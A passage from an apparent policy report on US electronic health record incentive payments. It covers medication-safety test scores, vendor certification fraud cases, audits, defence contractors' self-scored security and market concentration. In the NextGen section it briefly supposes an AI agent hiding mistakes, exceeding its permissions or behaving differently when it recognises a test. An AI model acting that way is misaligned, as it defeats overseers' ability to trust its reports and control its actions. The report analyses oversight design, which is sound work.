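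| Share of dangerous orders caught | 2009 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All orders | 53.9% | 65.6% |
| Basic checks | 69.8% | 85.6% |
| Advanced checks | 29.6% | 46.1% |
| Patient allergic to the drug (basic) | 92.9% | 98.4% |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's diagnosis (advanced) | 20.4% | 33.2% |

In 2018, after most of the hospital payments had gone out, the average hospital's software still missed about a third of the dangerous orders. The software did best on allergy warnings, which meaningful use required, but it was already catching 93% of the dangerous allergy orders in 2009, before the payments began.

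The payments may have contributed to the overall improvement, but these data cannot show how much, because there is no comparison group and the sample grew from 157 hospitals in 2009 to 1,812 in 2018. If the hospitals that joined later performed worse, the averages understate how much individual hospitals improved. Classen and colleagues think that hospitals that volunteer for the test probably care more about safety than others, so the true national figures are likely to be worse.

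The test also cannot compare electronic records with paper. A paper chart would score zero because it gives no warnings, but a pharmacist might still catch the error. Pharmacist review is only a partial safeguard, since the test's orders come from cases in which a pharmacist had reviewed the order and the patient was still harmed.

Higher scores seem to go with less harm. Classen and colleagues cite a 2013 study that found four fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions for every 5-point increase in score, a relative reduction of 43%. If the software caused all of this reduction, the national improvement of almost 12 points would have cut injuries by about 73%, which is hard to believe. Hospitals that set up their software carefully are probably careful in other ways too.

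### The same product before and after installation

Certification mostly tests a product before any hospital has installed it. In *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much this leaves out, using Medi-Span, a commercial database of the rules that determine when an EHR warns about a medication order. They gave the Leapfrog test to the product at its factory settings, with every possible warning turned on, and compared its score with those of 358 hospitals that used it between 2017 and 2019. They excluded two types of order that they could not test on the factory version.

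| Share of dangerous orders caught | Factory settings | Average hospital, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All orders | 94% | 65.7% |
| Potentially fatal orders | 100% | 81.2% |
| Drug interactions | 100% | 78.0% |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's age | 100% | 22% |
| Drug given by the wrong route | 50% | 95.3% |

Hospitals' overall scores in 2018 ranged from 24% to 100%, even though they all used the same database. The brand of EHR explained only about 0.1% of the variation. Most of the difference seems to come from how each hospital set up the software. Hospitals can choose how severe an interaction has to be, or how far a dose has to exceed the recommended amount, before the software gives a warning. For every type of order, at least one hospital caught nothing, which suggests that it had turned those warnings off or they did not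 work.

Part of the gap is probably justified, since hospitals have good reason to turn off trivial warnings. Co and colleagues do not report how many needless warnings the factory version produced, so its 94% is not a realistic target. Some warnings also depend on information that hospitals fail to keep up to date. For example, the product can warn about drugs that harm a fetus, but only if the patient's pregnancy is recorded.

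Missing 19% of potentially fatal orders is much harder to defend. Interaction warnings are also a concern. Meaningful use paid hospitals to enable them, yet the average hospital in this sample missed 22% of dangerous combinations in 2018 and 28% in 2019.

The hospitals did far better than the product on the wrong-route orders. Many hospitals remove dangerous options from the order menu so doctors cannot choose them. A test of the product alone would also miss this safeguard.

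Two of the five authors work for the company that makes Medi-Span, which has an interest in attributing poor results to hospitals' settings. But other evidence supports this explanation. Classen and colleagues found that at least one hospital on each of the nine leading EHR systems got a perfect score. Co and colleagues also cite preliminary 2024 results from a group of 16 hospitals whose scores ranged from 26% to 89%. All 16 used the same EHR and medication database, so a certificate for the product would have been the same at each hospital.

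Co and colleagues expect even more variation with AI. An AI tool's performance also depends on local patient data, which differ between hospitals, and it can drift as those data change. Co and colleagues recommend that hospitals test AI tools for medication orders in the same way at least once a year.

### What a public grade did

A payer could make payment depend on a test of the installed system. *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety* (Holmgren and Bates, 2021) provides some evidence on how hospitals might respond. In 2017 Leapfrog began giving its top grade, "Full Demonstration of Safety Standards", to every hospital that caught at least 50% of the dangerous medication orders in its test. Hospitals that caught between 30% and 50% got a lower grade, and Leapfrog published the results.

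Hospitals scoring 49% and 51% are probably much alike, so a difference in what they do next likely comes from the grade. Among 1,183 hospitals, those just below the line improved by 8.4 points more over the following year than those just above it. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 16.8 points), but 57 of 60 versions of the analysis gave a statistically significant result. Needless warnings did not increase, so hospitals had not simply turned on every warning.

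Hospitals can therefore improve an installed system within a year if someone measures it and publishes the result. The gain was clear for basic checks and too uncertain to judge for advanced ones. However, the comparison does not show whether the lower grade pushed hospitals to improve or the top grade reassured hospitals that were missing almost half of the dangerous orders. If that reassurance has a large effect, a low pass mark could slow improvement at the hospitals that clear it.

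Scores in 2017 did not cluster just above the 50% cutoff, as they might have if hospitals had gamed the test. But the cutoff was new that year, so hospitals had little chance to aim for it. Government payment also did not depend on the grade, and tying payment to it would give hospitals a stronger reason to cheat.

### Hospitals that went beyond the thresholds

In Murphy and colleagues' data from 2016, the average hospital among 2,362 entered 85% of its medication orders by computer, far above the 60% that Stage 2 required. This does not fit the prediction that hospitals will stop just above a threshold.

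This probably has more to do with cost than with enthusiasm. A hospital that keeps paper and computer orders side by side has to run two systems, so each extra percentage point of computer order entry does not cost the same. Once most doctors use the computer, moving the rest is easier. A safety practice that takes staff time for every case, such as reviewing the warnings that doctors override, would not become cheaper in this way.

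Murphy and colleagues then asked whether hospitals that exceeded the thresholds by more had better results. They compared seven meaningful use measures with patient satisfaction, Medicare spending and rates of several infections, and found small and inconsistent associations. In a typical hospital, a 10-point increase in the share of medication orders entered by computer was associated with an increase of about 1 point in the share of patients who gave the hospital the best rating, while the same increase for laboratory orders was associated with a decrease of about 1 point.

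It is hard to see why ordering drugs by computer would please patients but ordering blood tests by computer would annoy them, and Murphy and colleagues had no good explanation. They estimated almost 300 such associations, so a few of the odd results may be due to chance. They also found more infections after colon surgery in some hospitals that put more patients' records online. They attributed this to some other difference between the hospitals.

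These results are weak evidence for Murphy and colleagues' suggestion that the thresholds measured the wrong things. The data cover a single year, so they cannot show whether a hospital improved as it used its EHR more. Hospitals reported much of the data themselves, and those that did not report infections differed from those that did. More importantly, the study did not measure medication errors, which are the main thing computerised ordering should prevent. It also had no data on deaths, because the government had not released the 2016 figures.

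### Deaths

Hospitals with better electronic records also tend to be better in other ways, which makes it hard to isolate the records' effect on deaths. *Electronic Health Records and Quality of Care* (Yanamadala, Morrison and colleagues, 2016) studied patients in six states. Patients in hospitals with a full EHR had the lowest death rates, but the advantage disappeared after adjustment for other differences between patients and hospitals. Only 3.5% of the patients were in hospitals with no EHR, so the comparison group was small. The data also end in 2011, the year the payments began, so they cannot show benefits that take time to appear.

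Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein (2018) looked for such delayed benefits in *Electronic Health Records Associated With Lower Hospital Mortality*, the most informative study of deaths. According to *Health Affairs*, a notice from the John A. Hartford Foundation, which funded the study, they used data on 3,249 hospitals from 2008 to 2013. They measured how many patients aged 65 and over died within 30 days, across 15 common conditions. They counted how many basic EHR functions each hospital had and how long it had had them, rather than just whether it had an EHR.

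MDLinx's *Despite initial challenges, EHRs are being associated with reduced hospital mortality rates* reports that the average hospital initially had 5.7 EHR functions and a death rate of 13.46%, and added 0.6 functions a year. Each initial function was associated with a death rate 0.11 percentage points higher. As these functions matured, the rate fell by 0.09 points per function each year. Each function added during the study was associated with a further fall of 0.21 points a year.

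If the software caused all of this, the average hospital's original functions raised its death rate by about 0.6 percentage points at first. That increase would have disappeared after about 15 months, and after five years the rate would have been about 1.9 points lower than without the software. The functions would then have prevented roughly one death in seven, which seems too large an effect for basic record-keeping.

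Other factors probably explain some of it. A hospital that adds functions quickly may also be hiring better staff or improving its care in other ways. Hospitals that start with unusually high death rates also tend to move back towards the average whatever they do. The Rheumatologist points out that the study was not a controlled experiment. Adler-Milstein concluded more firmly, in a statement from UCSF (2018), that EHRs "are improving care", though perhaps less than policymakers had wanted.

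Small and non-teaching hospitals gained the most. Lin and colleagues suspect that large teaching hospitals were already working on quality and had less room to improve. This pattern is consistent with a real benefit from the software, but also with weaker hospitals catching up for other reasons.

Other studies have mixed results. *The effect of electronic medical record adoption on outcomes in US hospitals* (Lee, Kuo and Goodwin, 2013) used data from 2000 to 2007 to compare outcomes at 708 hospitals in the two years before and after adoption. Deaths within 30 days fell slightly, but more patients were readmitted. The systematic review *Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients* reports that more mature systems were generally associated with better outcomes. It also describes one study of meaningful use that found no significant link between meeting Stage 1 and mortality, and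 another that found lower mortality at hospitals that had attested.

Even if Lin and colleagues' estimate is right, it does not measure what the payments achieved. Hospitals bought the functions they had in 2008 without the programme's help, and these hospitals may have been the best able to use them. Hospitals that bought an EHR only because of the payments could have gained less. The ineligible hospitals made it possible to estimate the effect on adoption, but psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals treat such different patients that their death rates are almost no guide to what would have happened in an ordinary hospital without the money.

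## Investigations and audits: how the conditions were gamed

Investigators can demand internal emails, test records and the documents behind an attestation, so they can find out how a particular supplier or clinician got around a payment condition. Hospital data rarely show this. But investigators mostly hear about schemes that someone reports, so their cases don't show how common gaming is. One exception is an inspector general's audit of a random sample of clinicians, which supports a rough estimate of how many failed the condition.

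### How a false certificate becomes a liability

In meaningful use, when a supplier misled its certifier, it was the supplier's customers who claimed the bonus, often without knowing that anything was wrong. The supplier can still be liable under the False Claims Act, the main American law against defrauding the government, because the Act also covers anyone who knowingly causes another person's false claim.

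The Department of Justice's *United States' Complaint in Intervention*, filed in 2017 against the software company eClinicalWorks, sets out the terms of the False Claims Act. A false statement counts if it could influence a payment, and a certificate easily meets that test when payment requires one. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, so the government does not have to prove that a supplier intended to cheat. A liable supplier owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim.

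The Act also rewards informers by letting a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. In the detection inequality from the theory of faking, triple damages raise the fine and these rewards raise the chance of getting caught.

But the Act covers only false statements and claims. Most checkbox compliance, such as switching on drug warnings that doctors then ignore, involves neither, so the Act doesn't apply.

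### eClinicalWorks and the sixteen drug codes

eClinicalWorks was one of the largest sellers of EHR software in the United States. It settled the government's case in May 2017, and no court ruled on the allegations.

To be certified under the 2014 criteria, software had to send electronic prescriptions using RxNorm, a standard vocabulary that gives each drug, formulation and dose its own code. Shared codes let a pharmacy's computer identify exactly what the doctor ordered. The software therefore had to be able to retrieve any code in the RxNorm database.

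The certifier tested whether the software could retrieve RxNorm drug codes, using a script that suppliers could read in advance and that covered only sixteen drugs. According to the complaint, eClinicalWorks typed those sixteen codes directly into the software it used for the test. The certifier saw the right codes and approved the product in July 2013, although the software could not retrieve any other RxNorm code.

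In May 2015 the certifier retested the function with the same script and the same sixteen drugs, and the software passed again. eClinicalWorks later told the government that most of its customers had the real function by August 2016, three years after the software was certified.

In the meantime the software sent other drug codes, and some of them were wrong. A business partner warned eClinicalWorks in 2014 and 2015 that some prescriptions had codes that did not match the drug descriptions. In March 2016 the company told customers that such errors could lead a pharmacy to dispense the wrong drug or strength. It also warned that if a doctor customised a drug's strength, the software could lose the drug's code and stop checking for dangerous interactions. A doctor could truthfully attest that interaction warnings were on and still receive none for those prescriptions.

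The software also miscounted. One measure asked clinicians to give patients a summary after more than half of their office visits, but the company's report counted each patient only once, even if they visited several times. An auditor noticed this at one customer in July 2012, and an employee wrote in an internal email that the company had known about it "for a long time". Customers then entered the wrong figures in their attestations.

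The certifier did catch one failure by itself when it found in spring 2015 that the product did not meet the requirements for exporting patient data. An employee had earlier written that he did not think the company wanted "to make it easy to extract tons of patient data". The company may have had a commercial reason to fail this requirement, because customers who cannot take their data with them are less likely to leave.

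Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for a New York City health agency, filed the lawsuit in May 2015, alleging that bugs in the software made it ineligible for the programme. Under the settlement, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*, the company and three of its founders were liable for $154.92 million, a developer paid $50,000 and two project managers paid $15,000 each. Delaney received about $30 million.

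By November 2016, 39,480 clinicians and other providers had used the software to attest, so the settlement came to about $3,900 for each of them. The average clinician in the inspector general's audit had received about $24,300 from Medicare. If eClinicalWorks customers received similar amounts, they collected roughly $960 million, and the settlement recovered about a sixth of that. The government did not necessarily lose the full $960 million, because customers got a product with many working functions. Even so, a supplier that settles should not expect to pay three times what its customers received.

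For the next five years, the company had to let an independent organisation assess its software quality controls and report on them twice a year. The company also had to tell customers promptly about safety problems and let them move their data to another supplier without penalty. Unlike the sixteen-drug test, these terms covered the product in everyday use.

### NextGen and the version built for the test

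NextGen, another EHR company, agreed in 2023 to pay $31 million. The Department of Justice's *United States' Complaint in Intervention* (2023) alleges that the company passed certification in a different way, by putting missing functions into extra software that it prepared for the test and never sold in that form.

NextGen's main product could not do everything the 2014 criteria required. The company sold a separate set of templates that worked alongside this product, and it built some of the missing functions into a temporary version of those templates. The certifier asked suppliers to list any additional software they used in testing, but NextGen did not mention the templates. In March 2013, the certifier approved the main product as a complete EHR.

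One NextGen employee wrote that the approach amounted to "faking the certification", and a manager later wrote, "It was always hacked to pass." The company went ahead because it did not want to fall behind competitors, and a proper version would have taken at least two more months. It did not keep the temporary templates, so nobody can now establish exactly what they did. A payer could prevent such a loss of evidence by requiring suppliers to deposit a copy of whatever the certifier tests.

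When NextGen released the product that autumn, customers needed a revised version of the templates for many of the certified functions. Even with the templates, the software sometimes recorded the wrong medical code, and it miscalculated patients' body mass index.

Three later versions of the product inherited the certificate without testing because NextGen attested that its changes had not harmed the certified functions. Suppliers update AI systems often, so one bad test could cover many versions in this way.

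The whistleblowers were two nurses who used the software in South Carolina's prison system. They sued in November 2018 and received $5.58 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor NextGen Healthcare Inc. to Pay $31 Million*. The settlement came ten years after the test and long after Medicare had stopped paying clinicians these bonuses.

In both cases the people who exposed the fraud had seen the software's faults from the customer's side. Relying on such people may work less well for AI. A nurse can see that a body mass index is wrong, but a user may never notice that an AI agent has hidden a mistake or exceeded its permissions. An AI supplier could also train its model on published test questions, much as eClinicalWorks typed in the sixteen codes. A model might also behave differently when it recognises a test, even if nobody planned it.

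Both companies also allegedly paid customers for recommendations, so hospitals and clinicians that distrusted the certificate and asked other users instead could have received paid advice. eClinicalWorks paid up to $500 for each new clinician a customer referred, and it marked customers who would not praise the product as "not referenceable". NextGen gave credits of up to $10,000 when a recommendation led to a sale, without telling the buyer. A third company, Greenway Health, paid $57.25 million over similar allegations, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $57.25 Million*.

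### Practice Fusion and the prompts that drug makers paid for

Practice Fusion earned its money from drug advertising instead of software sales, as the law firm Dorsey (2020) explains. The company agreed to pay $145 million in 2020. The Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* separates what the company admitted from what the government only alleged.

Practice Fusion admitted that it had asked an opioid maker for nearly $1 million to create a prompt about pain that doctors would see while treating patients. The drug company's marketing department paid for the prompt and helped design it. Both companies expected it to make doctors prescribe more extended-release opioids, and Practice Fusion advertised the likely return on investment. Dorsey notes that the prompts were inconsistent with federal guidelines. Practice Fusion paid over $26 million in criminal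 fines and forfeiture, in the first criminal case against an electronic health record company.

The other $118.6 million settled civil claims, including allegations about thirteen more sponsored prompts. The government also alleged that Practice Fusion obtained its certificate by falsely stating that users could export their patients' data. After certification it disabled the export feature, so users had to ask the company for their own records.

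The programme rewarded clinicians partly for using prompts of this kind. Stage 1 required them, among other things, to "implement one clinical decision support rule", meaning software that gives advice at the moment of a decision. The requirement did not cover who had written the rule or whether it helped patients. Nothing known about the companies' conduct shows that a clinician used the opioid prompt to meet this requirement, but the wording would not obviously have ruled it out.

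Of the three cases, this one is the closest to a failure of an alignment property. The prompt worked as its designers intended, but it served the drug company instead of the patient. A test of whether software can display advice at the right moment would miss this. To find it, an assessor would have to check whether the advice was sound and who had paid for it. Practice Fusion's agreement with prosecutors included part of this check by requiring an independent body to approve any sponsored prompt before release.

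### Usability tests that left things out

Some suppliers obtained certificates without hiding anything. The 2014 criteria required them to test how well people could use their products and to file a report on the results. Usability affects safety because a confusing screen can lead a doctor to pick the wrong patient or dose. *Electronic Health Record Vendor Adherence to Usability Certification Requirements and Testing Standards* (Ratwani et al., 2015) reviewed the reports of 41 suppliers whose products had passed.

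Fourteen of the 41 (34%) did not state their design process, although certification required it. Twenty-six (63%) tested their products on fewer than the recommended 15 people. Only nine (22%) used at least 15 people with clinical backgrounds.

These omissions had the effect of gaming the conditions, whether or not the suppliers intended it. Some may simply have been careless, and the reports do not reveal their intent. The certifiers could see the gaps by reading the documents, and they approved the products anyway. This fits the prediction that certifiers will be lenient when suppliers choose and pay them, although the certifiers may also have treated the reports as a formality. Prosecutors would probably struggle to call such a report fraudulent, since the supplier had openly shown how little it did.

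### Clinicians who could not support their attestations

A 2017 audit by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, *Medicare Paid Hundreds of Millions in Electronic Health Record Incentive Payments*, covers $6.09 billion that Medicare paid to 250,470 clinicians between May 2011 and June 2014. Auditors asked a random sample of 100 clinicians for evidence supporting their attestations. Fourteen failed the audit, one of them for two reasons.

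| Problem | Clinicians |
|---|---|
| No evidence of the required review of data security risks | 6 |
| No evidence of a required list of patients with a given condition | 4 |
| No patient data behind the reported figures | 3 |
| Reported on 90 days instead of a full year | 1 |
| Under 20% of patient visits at sites with certified software (50% required) | 1 |

The fourteen had received $291,222. Scaling that up to all 250,470 clinicians gives an estimated $729 million in improper payments, or 12% of the total. The sample was small, so the 90% confidence interval is wide, from $402 million to $1.06 billion. The share of clinicians who failed could plausibly be between about 8% and 22%.

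These figures do not measure fraud. Twelve of the fourteen failed because they lacked documents, and some may have done the work but lost the proof. Conversely, a clinician who produced convincing paperwork without doing the work would have passed. An eClinicalWorks customer with tidy records would also have passed, because the software's certificate still looked valid. The auditors also excluded clinicians who were under investigation or whom Medicare's own contractor had already audited.

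Most of the missing evidence concerned requirements that clinicians could meet with a single action and a "yes" on the attestation website. Two of these, the security review and the patient list, account for ten of the fifteen problems. Reporting a percentage requires software to count something, which usually leaves a record, but a clinician can answer "yes" without one. The security review was one of the few requirements under which clinicians had to look for risks and fix them. An AI condition under which suppliers had to confirm that they had "conducted a risk assessment" would have the same weakness.

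CMS agreed to recover the $291,222. It only partly agreed to pursue the rest of the $729 million or to check a random sample of later attestations. CMS replied that it already audited the highest-risk cases and in 2013 had begun auditing some clinicians before paying them. The inspector general answered that these targeted audits were missing the kind of errors its own sample had found.

Targeted audits probably recover more money per case, but only a random sample can show how often the condition fails. A random sample also gives every recipient some chance of inspection, including those who know how to avoid looking risky.

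### Defence suppliers who scored themselves

Defence contracts are a closer parallel to a government buying AI, because the supplier both makes the claim and receives the money. Contracts that involve sensitive information require suppliers to put in place 110 security controls from the NIST SP 800-171 standard. Suppliers score their own compliance and enter the result in a government database. The scale runs from −203 to 110, so each missing control lowers the score by nearly three points on average.

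MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defence company, gave its own cybersecurity a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired told it that the real score was −142. The difference of 246 points is almost four-fifths of the scale. Skadden's *Government Contractor Settles FCA Case Over Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Violations* (2025) reports that only about 22% of the controls were in place, or roughly 24 of the 110. The company's security is unlikely to have worsened that much in the eighteen months between the two scores, since MORSECORP admitted that it had not fully implemented the controls at any point from January 2018 to February 2023.

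The company left the 104 in the database for almost another year. It changed the score in June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. The new score was 57, according to an analysis on the legal site JD Supra. That was still well short of the full 110 that the contracts required.

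MORSECORP paid $4.6 million, of which $851,000 went to the whistleblower, the company's head of security. There was no sign that anyone had stolen protected information. The Act is useful for rare but serious harms because the government can penalise a false safety claim without waiting for a disaster.

*For Better or MORSE* (Byers, Chao and colleagues, 2025) describes the case as the first such settlement over a supplier's failure to correct its own score after an outsider found a lower one. The settlement could give suppliers a reason not to hire a consultant, since a company without a second score has nothing to correct. The Act counters this by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but deliberate ignorance is harder to prove than a failure to act on a report.

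The case was the ninth cybersecurity settlement under a government initiative that began in 2021, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ’s Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025). The two largest were for $11 million each. Nine settlements in about three and a half years could mean that most suppliers score themselves honestly or that few insiders come forward, and the settlements alone don't show which.

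### The stalled move to outside assessment

The Pentagon responded to unreliable self-scoring with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Its first phase allows the Pentagon to require self-assessments. The second would have required many suppliers to pass an independent assessment from 10 November 2026 (Alspach, 2026, *CMMC*).

In July 2026 the department suspended the second phase and began a 60-day review. Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*, reports that self-assessments would stay but outside certification would not become compulsory as planned. The underlying security requirements did not change.

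Cost was one reason. The review's stated purpose was to reduce the burden on suppliers, especially smaller ones, according to *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026). Assessors were also scarce. Two months before the pause, *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) cited experts who said the programme needed thousands of assessors but had only around 100. A shortage on that scale raises fees and waiting times, and can shut out a supplier with good security because nobody is free to assess it.

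SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department received more than 1,100 responses to its review and that over half supported the pause. Most responses came from the suppliers that would have had to pay for the assessments, so that support is weak evidence about whether the assessments were worthwhile. In late October the department's task force outlined short- and medium-term steps to address the programme's problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

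For now the department relies on self-assessments and evaluations by government staff. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, also objects that CMMC focuses too much on a supplier's security at a single point in time. An outside assessor can correct a score like MORSECORP's, but eClinicalWorks also had an outside certifier, and its software passed the same predictable test twice.

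## Market data: vendor consolidation and the cost of being certified

Much of the cost of certification is the same whether a vendor has ten customers or a thousand, so tying payment to certification could push small vendors out of the market. The American market for hospital records software became much more concentrated after the meaningful use payments began. But hospital mergers, the convenience of sharing a vendor and the weaknesses of rival products explain much of this, so the payments probably sped up the concentration more than they caused it.

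### How concentrated the market became

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of a hundred equal firms scores 100. American competition authorities long called a market "highly concentrated" if it scored above 2,500.

The latest shares come from KLAS Research, a company that tracks hospitals' software contracts. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic grows EHR footprint among small health systems* reports that in 2025 Epic had 43.7% of acute-care hospitals, Oracle Health (formerly Cerner) 21.9%, Meditech 14.7%, TruBridge 7.6% and Altera 2.9%. Leaving out the smallest vendors, the index is:

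43.7² + 21.9² + 14.7² + 7.6² + 2.9² ≈ 2,670

The table shows the same calculation for earlier years. The 2016 figure uses the hospitals in Murphy and colleagues' sample, and the 2020 and 2024 figures use KLAS shares from Becker's Hospital Review's *Cerner slips 2nd year but holds dominance alongside Epic* and HIT Consultant.

| Year | Epic | Cerner / Oracle Health | Meditech | Index, by hospital |
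|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 24.8% | 23.1% | 24.3% | 1,880 |
| 2020 | 31% | 25% | 16% | 1,960 |
| 2024 | 42.3% | 22.9% | 14.8% | 2,600 |
| 2025 | 43.7% | 21.9% | 14.7% | 2,670 |

The 2016 sample is not quite comparable with the later figures. KLAS Research's *Uncertainty on Multiple Fronts Slowed EHR Purchases* acknowledges that Oracle Health's recent share may be slightly understated, because the company has declined to list its new contracts for two years.

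Epic sells mainly to large hospitals, so the market looks more concentrated when measured by beds than by hospitals. Epic had 54.9% of beds in 2024, and the concentration index by beds was about 3,680. *A problem of Epic proportion* (Abulibdeh, Crowson and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier work by Holmgren and Apathy, in which the index rose from 1,452 in 2012 to over 2,500 by 2018. That series probably crosses the threshold sooner because it counts beds.

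### How a payment condition can favour large vendors

If certification costs $1 million, a vendor with 1,000 hospital customers spends $1,000 per customer, and a vendor with ten spends $100,000. ONC defended its 2026 cut in the certification criteria partly as a way to lower this barrier for small vendors.

Deadlines also help vendors that already have a product and the staff to install it. With bonuses shrinking and penalties on the way, hospitals could not wait for something better. CEPR (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that this rush favoured the established vendors. Epic's sales grew 45% to $1.2 billion in 2011, the first year of payments. If a better product had arrived two years later, many hospitals would already have committed to another one. Abulibdeh and colleagues put the cost of leaving Epic at hundreds of millions of dollars or more for a large hospital group.

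Hospitals also feared losing the payment. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they had good reason to choose a vendor whose customers had already collected the money. The certificate did little to help them choose, because every serious product had one. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that weak tests let poor products into the market and so pushed hospitals towards vendors with a strong reputation. If so, a stricter test might have helped small vendors with good products by giving them a way to prove their quality.

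Large vendors can also influence the conditions for public payment. According to CEPR, Cerner and other companies funded a 2005 RAND Corporation study that projected savings of $81 billion a year from electronic records. The Congressional Budget Office criticised the study as too optimistic, but it helped persuade Congress to pay for the software. Epic's founder, Judy Faulkner, then sat on the committee that recommended criteria for meaningful use. The resulting rules on exchanging data between vendors were weak, although CEPR says it is unclear whether lobbying was the reason.

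Some of the cost of compliance fell on small buyers. CEPR cites a practice of six physicians that expected to pay its vendor $5,000 for a link to a public health registry and $5,000 for a patient portal, both of which Stage 2 required. If all six had started in 2011, their Medicare bonuses for 2014 would have totaled at most $24,000, and the two fees would have used up over 40% of that.

### Testing the causal claim

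The number of vendors seems to have risen at first, when it should have fallen if certification had kept small vendors out. Vest, Yoon and Bossak (2013), in *Changes to the electronic health records market*, followed 3,447 hospitals from 2006 to 2010 and found more vendors and more competition in local markets, especially among small hospitals. Those data end before the first payments, but The Healthcare IT Guy's *Consolidation and other insights from the 2014 Meaningful Use EHR Market Share* (2014) reports that the number of vendors whose customers had attested grew by 25% in one year.

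According to CEPR, KLAS counted over 1,000 vendors in 2009 and roughly 400 in 2019. Measured by hospital, the concentration index rose by only about 80 points between 2016 and 2020, then by about 710 points in the five years to 2025, long after most of the bonus money had been paid. Epic gained 12.7 percentage points in those five years. Oracle Health and Meditech, which can easily afford certification, together lost 4.4 points, and smaller vendors lost the other 8.3. The fixed cost of certification could therefore explain some of the recent concentration, but not the decline of Epic's largest rivals.

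Mandeville, Rahman and Gardner (2020), in *Consolidation in the Electronic Health Record Market, 2009-2017*, found that Rhode Island's inpatient market became highly concentrated while its outpatient market stayed competitive. Hospitals and clinicians both needed certified software to collect the bonus, so certification alone cannot explain the difference. However, the state is so small that one hospital group's decision can change the concentration index substantially.

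Hospital mergers fit that pattern better. *One or Two Health Systems Controlled the Entire Market* (Godwin, Levinson and Neuman, 2026) reports that one or two hospital groups provided all inpatient care in nearly half of metropolitan areas in 2024. A group usually wants all its hospitals on the same software. *Costs of Technological Frictions* (Dix, Moran and Nguyen, 2026) found that, among hospitals that changed vendor exactly once, 69% moved to their group's main vendor and 13% moved away from it. Mergers need not be recent to have this effect. An analyst cited by CEPR attributed only 15% of Epic's new contracts in 2022 to hospitals standardising after a merger.

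Hospitals also gain from having the same vendor as their neighbours. In a 2022 survey that Dix and colleagues cite, 38% of primary care doctors found it very easy to use records from outside organisations with the same vendor, compared with 8% for organisations with a different vendor. Among the hospitals that changed vendor once, 39% moved to the most common vendor in their area and 9% moved away from it.

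Product quality matters too. Epic installs its software with its own staff, and KLAS regularly ranks it near the top for customer satisfaction. Oracle's ratings have fallen since it bought Cerner in 2022, and 30% of the customers KLAS sampled said that Oracle Health was not part of their long-term plans. Abulibdeh and colleagues, who are critical of Epic, argue that Epic's troubled installations in Norway, Denmark, Finland and the United Kingdom are evidence against the idea that technical superiority explains its success.

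Even if these rival explanations are right, the programme still bears some responsibility for consolidation. It paid thousands of hospitals to choose a vendor within a few years, before vendors had to make their systems exchange data well. Once hospitals were locked in, the advantage of using the same vendor as other hospitals could favour whichever company was ahead. Making good data exchange a condition of payment from the start would have weakened that advantage, and the lack of such a condition probably helped the largest vendors more than the cost of certification did.

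### Start-ups and product development

Venture capital data show whether investors thought new companies could still succeed. Lite and colleagues examined 70,982 investments in American companies from 2000 to August 2018. Health software companies received $2.7 billion before the HITECH Act and $6.2 billion in the nine and a half years after it. The dollar amount invested in them grew by 13.0% a year, compared with 6.9% for venture capital as a whole.

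The number of very early, or "seed", investments is a better guide to entry.

| Seed deals as a share of all deals | Before the Act | After the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Companies related to EHRs | 2.5% | 15.5% |
| All health software | 2.9% | 23.8% |
| All other venture capital | 3.8% | 19.2% |

After adjusting for the general upward trend, Lite and colleagues found that the seed share for health software rose by 5.1 percentage points more than for venture capital overall, and by 13.6 points more than for the rest of health care. But the difference between health software and other software and technology companies was −0.8 points (95% confidence interval −5.4 to 3.9), essentially zero. Health software seems to have benefited from cheaper computing along with the rest of the technology industry. Lite and colleagues do not claim that the Act caused the change.

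So the programme did not visibly stop new companies from entering the market, but the study gives little reason to think that it encouraged competitors to Epic. Only 33 of the seed deals after the Act went to companies related to EHRs, and many of those may have sold add-ons to existing systems. These data would count a start-up that builds a scheduling tool for Epic's customers as a new entrant, even though such a tool, if anything, strengthens Epic's position.

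Certification may also have changed what existing vendors worked on. In *The HITECH Era in Retrospect*, Halamka and Tripathi (2017) argue that vendors had to divert programmers to certification requirements, which left "little available capacity for innovation" based on what users needed. This is the multitask problem again, on the supplier's side. Halamka and Tripathi have over fifty years of industry experience between them, but their article is an opinion piece without figures. Their argument does fit accounts of hospitals that postponed their own safety software to meet the same rules.

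Some of the effort produced messages that nobody needed to read. The programme counted secure messages sent between providers, and many organisations set up "dead letter boxes" to receive them.

Halamka and Tripathi are less convincing when they call "information blocking", the deliberate obstruction of data exchange, a myth. In 2015 ONC told Congress that some vendors and hospitals were knowingly interfering with exchange. Its evidence was mostly complaints about vendors' fees, contracts and proprietary formats, which do not establish how common the practice was. But a vendor that profits from lock-in would have had little reason to use spare programming time to make it easier for customers to leave.

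### Hospitals left behind

Small and independent hospitals got the software, but they use it less to exchange data with others. CEPR cites survey results on how many hospitals often or routinely send, receive, search for and integrate records, the four kinds of data exchange the government tracks.

| Hospitals that routinely exchange data | Share |
|---|---|
| Large / small | 53% / 38% |
| Urban / rural | 47% / 36% |
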